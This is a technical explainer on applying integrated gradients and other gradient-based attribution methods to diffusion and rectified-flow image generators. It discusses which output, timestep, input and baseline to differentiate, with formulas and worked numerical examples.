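# Integrated gradients and other gradient-based attribution for diffusion image generators

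## What do attribution methods compute, and how does a denoising image generator work?

A text-to-image generator is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion and Flux, two well-known families, start from random noise and remove it in many steps, with the prompt guiding every step. For example, the prompt "monkey with hat walking" produces a picture of a monkey in a hat. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the source of this example, investigates which word of the prompt produced which part of the picture in Stable Diffusion.

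Since about 2013, researchers have used a family of methods to explain the outputs of classifiers, the networks that sort pictures into categories. These methods differentiate the network's output with respect to its input and treat the derivatives as a measure of what mattered in the input. Applying them to an image generator is harder than it looks, and understanding why requires knowing both what the methods compute and what happens inside the generator.

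### Attribution, from the plain gradient to integrated gradients

An attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to a chosen output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it for a function $F$ that turns $n$ input numbers into one output number, an input $x$, and a baseline $x'$, which is a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The attribution is a list of $n$ numbers, where the $i$-th is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives nearly the same definition without the baseline, as the contribution of each input feature to a chosen target neuron. Scores can be positive or negative, and heatmaps usually show features that raise the output in red and features that lower it in blue.

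The simplest candidate for such a score is the plain gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argue for it from the linear case. If a classifier's score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would measure its pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given picture, and that function's weights are the gradient. One backward pass, which works out derivatives from the output back to the input, computes all of them. Drawn as a heatmap, the result is called a saliency map. These maps carry information about where objects are. By adding a colour-based segmentation step, the paper's method located objects with 46.4% error in a 2013 contest, using a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which trained on object locations, had 29.9% error.

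A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which is not quite the same as how much that input contributes. Multiplying the gradient by the input gets closer. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, explain the product $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$ as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if that input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. In images where black is coded as zero, however, a black ball on a white background gets a score of zero no matter how much the classifier depends on it.

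That example comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, whose main concern was a different defect, the speckled look of saliency maps. They followed the derivative for one pixel along a series of pictures so alike that a person could not tell the first from the last, and it swung widely all the same. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise:

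$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range looked best to the researchers, and they saw little change beyond about 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because nobody had a correct map to compare with.

Grad-CAM does not go all the way back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at a late layer of the network, where the picture has become a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern. They average the gradient of the output $y$ over each grid's $Z$ positions to get one weight per grid, and then add up the weighted grids:

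$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the heatmap shows only positions that raise the output. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues tried, but the method works with any differentiable quantity as $y$, such as a word in a caption.

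Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, looks at the gradient along a whole path instead of at one point:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In words: go in a straight line from the baseline to the input, average the gradient on the way, and multiply by the distance covered in that coordinate. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

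$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation network, being more strongly nonlinear, took 100 to 1,000. What makes the error easy to check is a property with the name completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

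By the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path, the IG scores sum to the difference in outputs between the input and the baseline. Anyone who computes IG can check this sum and use more points along the path if it doesn't match.

### A function that saturates

A function of one variable is enough to make the case for averaging along a path. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises linearly from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Only $x$ changed, so it should get all the credit.

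The plain gradient at 2 is 0, because the function is flat there. Gradient times input is also 0, since $2 \times 0 = 0$. (*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey from 2025, presents the multiplication as a remedy for saturation, but it can't be one where the gradient is exactly 0.) SmoothGrad almost always gives 0 too. With noise at 10% of the range from 0 to 2, a noisy copy would have to land five standard deviations away to reach the slope, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Along IG's path, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, exactly the change in output. Approximating the score with a numerical sum gives 0.8 with five points and 0.96 with twenty-five.

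Real networks saturate too. When a model is already confident, its gradient can shrink even for an input that was decisive. For this reason, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) chose IG over the plain gradient in *GRAINS*, a method for steering language models away from unwanted answers. *GRAINS* also shows how to apply IG to text. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers. IG scores every number in the list. Nguyen and colleagues add up the scores within each embedding to get one signed score per token, using only 5 to 20 points on the path. Because they don't take absolute values before adding, completeness still holds, meaning the token scores sum to the change in output.

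Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input ½. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. This ambiguity is common in image generators because many words in a prompt only have their effect in combination.

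All the formulas so far take $F$ to return one number. A function that returns $m$ numbers from $n$ inputs has a derivative for every pair, and together they fill a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the Jacobian:

$$J_{ji} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The Jacobian here has one row for each output value, as in *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026). A classifier's score for one class has a Jacobian with one row, which is the gradient. A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture has 786,432 values, so its Jacobian with respect to the prompt has 786,432 rows. One backward pass computes one row, or one weighted sum of rows.

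### One generation from prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 2.0, the model that generated the walking monkey, has three parts: a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The text encoder is a language model that processes the prompt once and returns an embedding for each token. These embeddings, written $c$, stay the same for the rest of the generation.

Next, the program draws the starting noise, an array of Gaussian random numbers. Reusing the seed, the number that fixes all the randomness in one run, reproduces the same noise. The array is smaller than the final picture because the denoiser works on a compressed form of the image, called the latent. A separate network, an autoencoder, has learned to convert pictures into latents and back. Until the last step, "image" means this latent.

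The denoiser does the main work, and its training explains what it does. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, the trainer takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ sets the mixture. At low $t$, $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the image is nearly clean; at the highest, $T$, it is close to 0 and the image is nearly all noise. From $x_t$, $t$ and $c$ the denoiser has to predict $\epsilon$. Whoever has a prediction of the noise can solve the same equation for the image, and the solution is the predicted clean image:

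$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At the start of a generation this is a poor picture. Given nothing but noise, the best guess in the squared-error sense is an average over all the images that fit the prompt, so it comes out as a blur. The sampler, the rule that leads from one step to the next, therefore does not jump straight to $\hat x_0$. It mixes noise back in, a little less than before:

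$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Then it calls the denoiser again on the result, and repeats this until $t=0$. This sequence of calls is the sampling chain. Early diffusion models used 1,000 timesteps. Song and colleagues showed that the same trained network can skip most of them and produce good images 10 to 50 times faster, and Tang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion with 30 timesteps.

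In the last term of the update, $z_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. If $\sigma_t = 0$ at every step, the sampler is deterministic, so for a given prompt the starting latent uniquely determines the generated image (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026). With $\sigma_t > 0$, new randomness enters at every step, and two runs from the same starting noise drift apart. This matters little for attribution if the seed also fixes every $z_t$, because the noise terms are then constants and the image is again a differentiable function of the prompt. Otherwise, a comparison between two prompts mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the random noise.

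In practice generators also exaggerate the prompt's influence. The usual technique is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they discard the condition at random and put a null token in its place, so that one network learns to denoise both with a condition and without. Their condition was a class label; a text-to-image model has a null prompt, the empty text, for the same purpose. At each step the sampler calls the denoiser both ways and combines the results:

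$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

With $w=0$ there is no guidance. With $w=2$ the guided prediction is three times as far from the null-prompt prediction as the ordinary prediction is. If $x_t$ is held fixed, the second term does not depend on the prompt, so guidance multiplies the derivative with respect to the prompt by $1+w$. This does not hold over several steps, because both terms depend on $x_t$, which the prompt has already affected in earlier steps.

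If the noise predictions were exact, the difference between the two terms in guidance would be proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x_t)$, the log-probability of the prompt given the noisy image. Guidance would then contain an implicit classifier whose score one could differentiate. But Ho and Salimans point out that a real network's predictions need not be the gradient of any function that outputs a single number, so there may be no such classifier.

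When the chain has reached $t=0$, the decoder turns the latent into pixels, in one pass.

Many newer generators are rectified-flow models, which follow the same outline with simpler arithmetic. One is Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024). Its training mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. The predicted clean image is then $z_t - t\,v$. *DiTailed* (2026) also classes Flux and Qwen-Image as rectified-flow models.

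### Two ways for words to reach the image

Denoisers come in two main designs, and they differ in how the prompt gets in. The older one, in Stable Diffusion 2.0, is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again. Between the convolutions sit cross-attention layers. In each of them every image position compares itself with every prompt token, and a softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1:

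$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

$Q$ comes from the image positions, $K$ comes from the token embeddings, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each position then receives a mixture of token information in proportion to the attention weights. These weights form the cross-attention map, which many people treat as an explanation in its own right. Information flows only from text to image, so every layer at every timestep uses the same embeddings $c$.

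Diffusion transformers like the one in Stable Diffusion 3 drop that separation. Esser and colleagues cut the latent into patches of 2 by 2, turn each patch into a token, and join the image and text tokens into one sequence. The two kinds of token have separate weights but share a single attention operation, so information flows in both directions between text and image. By the middle of the network, the token that began as "hat" also contains information from the image. The attention weights are no longer a simple table of image positions against words, because each softmax normalizes over both kinds of token. The prompt also affects the image without passing through attention, through a summary vector that enters together with the timestep and rescales the activations in every block. A gradient with respect to the text encoder's embeddings covers both routes if the summary vector is among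 the inputs.

### What a classifier supplies and a generator does not

For a classifier, the number to differentiate is the score of the class in question. A generator outputs hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and no single one measures whether the image contains a hat, so the user of the method has to define a number that does. A classifier's gradient also takes only one forward pass and one backward pass. A 30-step generation with guidance evaluates the denoiser 60 times, and each step's output feeds into the next. A derivative can cover one step or all 30, and these are different quantities.

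Most users of image classifiers accept a black image as the baseline because it shows no object and scores near zero. A prompt has several possible baselines, including the null prompt and a row of zeros, and none is standard. Finally, a classifier usually receives a clean photograph, while a denoiser receives $x_t$, which is almost entirely noise early in the chain. The gradient for the word "hat" depends on that noise as well as on the word.

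## Which output, which timestep and which input should be differentiated?

Measuring how much the word "hat" contributed to the picture of the walking monkey requires choosing a number to differentiate, a point in the sampling chain, and a version of the word to vary. Each combination gives different scores for the same picture, so no single set of scores is the attribution for that image.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) makes this argument for text. In its example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If everything before "noir" can receive credit for it, integrated gradients assigns most of the credit to "Le chien est", since those words help predict what comes next, but if only the English prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Over 120 questions, when a language model's own earlier output could receive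 credit, that output received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Anyone who read these figures as a measure of the prompt's influence would underestimate it. Nguyen therefore wants every published attribution to specify the score, what stays fixed, the output it explains, the generation process, and which inputs can receive credit.

### The output

An image generator offers at least six kinds of output to differentiate:

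| Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Noise prediction at one step | How does the word change what the denoiser removes now? |
| Predicted clean image at one step | How does the word change the denoiser's current estimate of the picture? |
| Final image | How did the word change the picture that came out? |
| One pixel or region | How did the word change this spot? |
| Score from another model | How did the word change that model's rating of the picture? |
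| Internal feature | How does the word change one activation inside the denoiser? |

The easiest way to turn a picture or a noise prediction into a single number is to add up all its values. This runs without error, but the resulting map shows what affects brightness, because the sum of a picture's pixels is its average brightness times the number of pixels. Adding a white hat over dark fur raises the sum, adding a black hat against a white sky lowers it, and adding a grey hat over equally grey fur leaves it unchanged, so "hat" scores zero in that last case even though a hat has appeared. Summing the output adds up all the rows of the Jacobian, so a pixel that gets lighter cancels one that gets darker. The sum is even less meaningful for a latent, whose channels are not colours. Restricting the sum to a single region still measures that region's brightness.

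Squared distance from a reference picture $r$ avoids the cancellation. If $x(c)$ is the picture as a function of the prompt embeddings $c$, then

$$F(c) = \lVert x(c) - r\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_c F = 2J^{\top}\big(x(c) - r\big)$$

The scores now depend on $r$. If $r$ is the generated picture itself, the bracket is zero and so is every plain gradient.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) use another picture generated from the same prompt as their reference, to map the variety that a prompt like "A picture of a cat" allows. They add noise to one generated cat, have the denoiser of SDXL (a larger Stable Diffusion model) predict the clean latent, and measure the squared distance between this prediction and the latent of a second cat. The gradient of that distance with respect to the embedding of "cat" shows how to change the embedding to bring the first cat closer to the second.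 From 10,000 such gradients per concept, they extract the main directions of variation. Moving the embedding along these directions changed the picture by 0.22 to 0.29 on DreamSim, a measure of perceptual distance, depending on the concept. Random directions of the same length changed it by less than 0.1.

They also used 200 pairs of pictures to compare four ways of measuring the distance between the two latents. Plain squared error brought the first picture closest to the second, at a DreamSim distance of 0.411. Lining up the two objects beforehand made almost no difference (0.412), and two measures that ignore position did worse (0.444 and 0.453).

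At a single step, it hardly matters whether the output is the noise prediction or the predicted clean image. With $x_t$ fixed, the formula for the predicted clean image gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial c} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial c}$$

At any one step, the two Jacobians differ only by a factor that is the same for every word and pixel. The factor's magnitude changes across steps, from about 10 where $\alpha_t = 0.01$, near the noisy end, to about 0.1 where $\alpha_t = 0.99$. Summing gradients of the predicted clean image over steps, instead of gradients of the predicted noise, therefore increases the noisy step's weight relative to the cleaner one by a factor of about a hundred.

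The noise prediction can also produce a saliency map without any derivative. *MagicFusion* (2023) subtracts the null-prompt prediction from the prompted one, takes the absolute value, and blurs the result. The map shows where the prompt as a whole acts at that step, but it can't separate the effects of individual words.

People can look at the predicted clean image, but it can differ from the final image. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, gave SDXL the prompt "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa" and got a picture with only a dog. The predicted clean image at an intermediate step contained a cat's face. An attribution for that face could correctly give the word "cat" a high score at that step. But the final picture has no cat, and the interesting question is which later step removed it.

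A score from another model lets the user ask about content directly. The usual candidate is CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to rate how well a text fits an image. With $S$ for the rating of the final image $x_0$, the gradient splits in two:

$$\frac{dS}{dc} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{dx_0}{dc}$$

The generator supplies only the second factor. If CLIP is insensitive to the colour of hats, the word "red" scores low no matter how red the hat is, so the attribution partly explains CLIP. The text that CLIP compares the picture with also has to stay constant. Otherwise a word can receive attribution for changing that text, even if it has no effect on the picture.

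Skierś and colleagues measured how far CLIP and SDXL disagree. They moved in even steps from one prompt's embeddings to another's, for example from "Person" to "Old person", with the noise fixed, and recorded the CLIP embedding of each generated image. Across 700 such series, the straight-line distance between the first and last CLIP embeddings averaged only 17% of the length of the path between them. They conclude that the two models organize visual change differently. Part of the effect may be random jitter, though, because consecutive steps along the path had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and independent random errors around a straight line would give about −0.5. Either jitter or a real difference between the models would affect a gradient taken through CLIP.

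A simple detector of local change can replace a large trained scorer, as in work on super-resolution, the sharpening of small images. Differentiating an internal feature requires no scorer, but someone has to establish what the feature represents.

### One step or the whole chain

The prompt enters the computation again at every step, so its influence on the picture has many routes. Write one sampler step, including guidance, as $x_{t-1} = \Phi_t(x_t, c)$. A chain of two steps is then

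$$x_1 = \Phi_2(x_2, c), \qquad x_0 = \Phi_1(x_1, c)$$

and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dx_0}{dc} = \frac{\partial \Phi_1}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial \Phi_1}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial \Phi_2}{\partial c}$$

The term $\partial\Phi_1/\partial c$ is the direct effect of the prompt at the last step, with the noisy image $x_1$ fixed. The product after it is the prompt's effect on $x_1$ one step earlier, carried forward through the last step. Together they make up the total effect, but attribution at the last step alone omits the product.

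Single-step attribution can miss most of a word's effect because it ignores the effect that passes through earlier steps. Suppose all quantities are single numbers, $c$ represents the word, and $x_1 = x_2 + 2c$ and $x_0 = 3x_1 - c$. The direct effect of $c$ at the last step is −1, while its total effect is $-1 + 3\times 2 = 5$. Single-step attribution would therefore give the word a small negative score, even though the word increased the output overall.

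For $T$ steps the total effect is a sum with one term per step:

$$\frac{dx_0}{dc} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \Phi_1}{\partial x_1}\cdots\frac{\partial \Phi_{t-1}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial \Phi_t}{\partial c}$$

Adding up the direct effects of all the steps does not give this sum, because it leaves out the factors that multiply them. Those factors measure how much of a change at step $t$ remains at the end, since a later step can amplify the change or remove it, as with the cat's face. Computing them requires differentiating through the whole chain, which takes a lot of memory.

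The direct effect measures only what the word does at the current step, given the half-finished image $x_t$. Late in the chain, the hat is already visible in $x_t$ and the denoiser may be able to finish it without the word, so "hat" can score close to zero at the steps where the hat looks clearest.

Integrated gradients do not remove the difference. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply IG to a language model that starts from a masked text and fills it in over 64 steps. At each step they keep the partly written text $X_t$ fixed and integrate from activations without the prompt to activations with it. Completeness holds at every step, in the form

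$$\sum_i s_t[i] = F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \varnothing)$$

where $s_t[i]$ is the score of token $i$, $C$ is the prompt and $F_t$ measures the model's confidence in the text it is producing. They describe the scores as an exact decomposition of the causal effect of inserting the prompt. That is true of one step only. The text $X_t$ came about under the prompt, and it remains in place when the prompt disappears from the right-hand term. A model that had never received the prompt would probably have written something else by then.

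Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, deliberately hold the noisy image $x_t$ fixed. To find which training pictures lie behind a feature of a generated one, they compare the denoiser's internal activations under two prompts that differ only in that feature. Both prompts act on the same $x_t$, so whatever the two have in common largely cancels. The researchers also keep each step's results separate. In their example of a watercolour dog, one training picture may support the dog and another the watercolour style, at different steps, and a single total could rate the two pictures equally. A series of direct effects can therefore contain information that the total effect hides, although it doesn't add up to the total.

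### Steps do not count equally

Gradients also differ in size between timesteps. Skierś and colleagues found that the gradient reaching the concept's token generally grows with noise and is largest at the noisiest steps. For large models, they collect gradients only at the noisiest step. They attribute the peak to the prompt's importance early on, when the picture's layout takes shape. This fits Gandikota and Bau's observation that SDXL took roughly the first 30% of its steps to settle a picture's structure.

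The size of the peak is weaker evidence than it looks, however. ELROND differentiates an error in the predicted clean latent, so every gradient includes the factor that reaches 10 at $\alpha_t = 0.01$. The same experiment on the noise prediction might peak elsewhere. Comparing results is more informative. Over 500 pairs, gradients from the noisiest of 50 steps did slightly better than gradients from timestep 36, bringing pictures to a DreamSim distance of 0.404 from their targets, compared with 0.415.

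Averaging over all steps also has a drawback, which Skierś and colleagues found with a small model trained to draw simple shapes. Its circles could vary in six known attributes: three colour channels, size, and two coordinates of position. They averaged gradients over 200 timesteps and checked whether the result pointed towards the attributes that had to change. The correlations were positive but moderate, from 0.37 for green to 0.74 for horizontal position. They think this is mainly due to the averaging, because steps where the prompt barely affects an attribute dilute the steps where it has more effect.

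Researchers studying which training pictures shaped an output have examined the size problem more closely. They take gradients with respect to the network's parameters instead of the prompt. In *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) started from TracIn, which compares the gradient of the training loss on a training picture with the gradient on a test picture. TracIn counts the training picture as influential if the two gradients are large and point the same way. Their version for diffusion models averages over timesteps.

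On a model trained on 10,000 paintings, the size of a painting's gradient depended heavily on the timestep at which the painting came up in training. Xie and colleagues took 500 paintings with almost no influence on a test picture and recomputed their influence scores at the timestep where each one's gradient was largest. Changing only the timestep raised these paintings by an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000.

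Their remedy, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides every gradient by its length, so that only direction counts. On a model of celebrity faces, the uncorrected method often returned the same training pictures, and only 31% of the top-ten entries for 16 test pictures were distinct, compared with 96% after the correction. In another test, the training set held 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. The uncorrected method often attributed aeroplanes to zeros, and the correction largely stopped this. Both methods were about equally good at picking out the zeros as unusual, so this common check would have missed the problem.

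The lesson applies only partly to prompts. A sum of raw single-step gradients gives most weight to the steps with the largest gradients, which may be large for reasons unrelated to the word. But rescaling every step's gradient to the same length breaks completeness and discards real differences between steps, such as when the prompt has almost no effect at one of them. The total effect needs no rescaling because the chain rule determines each step's weight.

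Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, argue against combining steps at all. They also trace pictures to training data, and they compute a separate attribution for each step, using the predicted clean image as a stand-in for all the final images that could still follow from $x_t$. One step needs only one backward pass. More importantly, particular features tend to form within a few steps. They found those steps by stopping a 1,000-step generation of a horse at various points, finishing it many times from each point with fresh noise, and counting how often a classifier saw a horse. The share of images classified as horses rose steeply between timesteps 650 and 500. This model had no prompt, so the experiment didn't directly test the influence of words, but the same method can be used to choose a timestep by when the relevant feature forms rather than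 by the size of the gradient.

The timestep can even reverse the sign of a score. Georgiev and colleagues found training pictures that helped early in the chain and hurt later. In their example, pictures of horses pushed the generation towards a horse before its subject was settled. Afterwards, horses also appeared among the pictures with the most negative scores. Their explanation is that the generation could by then only become a horse, but details such as its colour were still open, and a horse of another colour pulled it the wrong way. Averaging over the chain would have cancelled these opposite effects, so a picture that had influence at both stages would have appeared to have little.

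To check the scores, Georgiev and colleagues removed the 200 to 1,000 most influential training pictures for timestep 400, retrained the model, and used the new model only between timesteps 400 and 300. This changed the generated pictures more than removing the most similar-looking training pictures did. They then tested the whole chain, using scores from timestep 300 and generating again from the same seed. The removal again had a clear effect, so attribution at a single step can give some information about the final image. Choosing a timestep cannot separate features that form at the same time, so in such cases they restrict the output to a hand-drawn region. Their output is the denoising error in that region, so it measures more than brightness.

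Sometimes the architecture limits the choice. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-CAM*, explain models that look at a photograph and write a text about it by filling in masked words over several steps. Their method adapts Grad-CAM. It adds up the scores of the chosen answer words at the end of the process and differentiates the sum with respect to the image features at an earlier step $s$:

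$$G^{(s)} = \frac{\partial}{\partial A^{(s)}} \sum_{t\in\mathcal T} z_{\text{final}}[t]$$

Here $A^{(s)}$ is the grid of image features, $\mathcal T$ is the set of answer positions and $z_{\text{final}}$ is the final scores. A step qualifies only if the network's hidden states still contain a full set of image positions. In LaViDa, the model tested, only the first step qualifies. The formula also shows that "the timestep" can be two choices, the step where the input enters and the step where the output is read.

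On 40,504 photographs with hand-drawn outlines, the heatmaps overlapped the objects by 30.1%, compared with 20.0% for the best earlier method. The choice of timestep does not explain this gain, because the overlap was only 20.1% without the four clean-up operations that Zuo and colleagues apply to the heatmaps afterwards. Overlap also measures only whether a heatmap is where a person would expect it to be, so it does not show what the model used.

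### The input

When the prompt is fixed, pictures differ only because of the random noise, so the starting noise is the right input for questions such as why the monkey stands on the left. The attribution then gives a score to each position in the starting latent and none to the words in the prompt. A later noisy image $x_t$ can also be the input, but the prompt has already influenced it, so its scores combine the effects of the noise and the prompt.

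For words, the two main candidates are the raw word embeddings at the start of the text encoder and the embeddings $c$ at its end. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder comes from CLIP, computes them. The encoder first looks up each token's raw embedding, a fixed list of numbers, in a table, so "hat" has the same one in every prompt. A transformer then turns the whole sequence into $c$.

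In that transformer, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "monkey with hat walking", the output for "walking" carries information about the hat, but the output for "monkey" does not. The encoder also fills short prompts to a standard length with padding tokens. Because these come last, they carry information about the entire prompt. The marker that opens every prompt has nothing before it, so its output is always the same. Yu and colleagues found that this marker has no meaning of its own but that generation fails without it. If the IG baseline is the null prompt, the marker scores exactly zero because its output is the same in the baseline and the input. It can score very high if the baseline is a row of zeros.

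The chain rule relates the two ends of the encoder. Let $e_i$ be the raw embedding of token $i$ and $c_j$ the encoder's output at position $j$. Then

$$\frac{dF}{de_i} = \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial F}{\partial c_j}\,\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial e_i}$$

An attribution to $e_i$ includes word $i$'s effect through every position it influences. An attribution to $c_i$ covers only position $i$, including what it has absorbed from earlier words, so it misses the part of word $i$ that reaches the denoiser through later positions. This is the same distinction as between total and direct effects, but within the text encoder. Information spreads further in Flux, which also uses a T5 text encoder, because every T5 token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

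Experiments show how much information travels by these side routes. Yu and colleagues masked the encoder's output for one word at a time and generated the picture again. Its overall content stayed the same unless they masked the opening marker. Masking all the word positions changed the picture a great deal, while masking the same number of padding positions hardly changed it. These are judgements by eye on example pictures, but they agree with a failure that Azarian, Das and colleagues (2024) report in *Segmentation-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

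Azarian and colleagues wanted to strengthen guidance for each patch of the picture by comparing the prediction from the full prompt with a prediction that lacks the concept most relevant to that patch. Leaving out that concept's encoder output had almost no effect, because the later embeddings still contained information about the word and self-attention brought it back from other patches. They call this problem conditioning leakage and describe the resulting guidance gradients as "small and ineffective". Setting the concept's attention weight to 0 should have been enough to remove it, but they had to multiply the weight by −10. A small score for an encoder output is therefore weak evidence that the word had little influence.

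Encoder outputs remain useful for studying the denoiser because it receives them directly and a user can edit them one by one. Yu and colleagues replaced only the output for "dog" with the one for "cat" and kept the background, whereas changing the word in the prompt altered the whole scene. ELROND also works with encoder outputs and assumes that a token mostly controls its own object, but Skierś and colleagues report that a large change to one subject's embedding can also alter another subject in the picture.

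The link between positions and words is even looser in layers beyond the encoder's output. Aswal and Hudelot use the activations of successive layers as the input for IG. In one example, chosen for its clarity, their language model correctly answers that "channel" means the same thing in two sentences. For the same prompt, answer and method, the token "France" counts against that answer in the shallowest layers but in favour of it by the middle layers.

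## What should the baseline be?

Integrated gradients (IG) divides the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the total as well as the individual scores. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), the baseline is one run of a financial forecast rather than a representation of absence, and the input is a later run. The scores divide the change in the forecast among the inputs that changed.

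A small function shows how much the scores depend on the baseline. Let $u$ be 1 for colour words and 0 for all others, let $v$ be 1 for "red", −1 for "blue" and 0 for all other words, and let the output be $f = u + 2v$. The word "red" is then the input (1, 1), with an output of 3. From the baseline (0, 0), a word that names no colour, the output rises by 3 and the scores are (1, 2). From the baseline "blue", which is (1, −1) and has an output of −1, the output rises by 4 and the scores are (0, 4). The score for $u$ is now 0 because "red" and "blue" are both colour words. Both sets of scores are correct for their own baselines, and using more points on the path would not change them, because the gradient of $f$ is (1, 2) everywhere.

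Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys an absence of signal and has an output near zero. A low output alone is not enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the classifier's score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions from that baseline could contain traces of the alteration. Absence is harder to define for an image generator because no prompt is sure to produce an empty picture. The model generates something even without any text, so a baseline can only represent the absence of some particular information.

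### Zeros and the null prompt

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest setting every embedding to zero. In a denoiser with cross-attention, each token's value vector is a linear function of its embedding, so if all embeddings are zero, cross-attention carries no information from the text to the image.

Whether the denoiser normally receives an all-zero text embedding depends on the model. In Stable Diffusion it does not, because the null prompt is the text encoder's output for an empty string, which, as *DiG-IN* (2023) explains, is not a row of zeros. For SDXL, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes a setting, on by default, that replaces the embeddings of an empty negative prompt with zeros. The negative prompt is the text in the second term of guidance, and it is empty unless the user writes one, so the zero baseline and the null prompt are the same by default.

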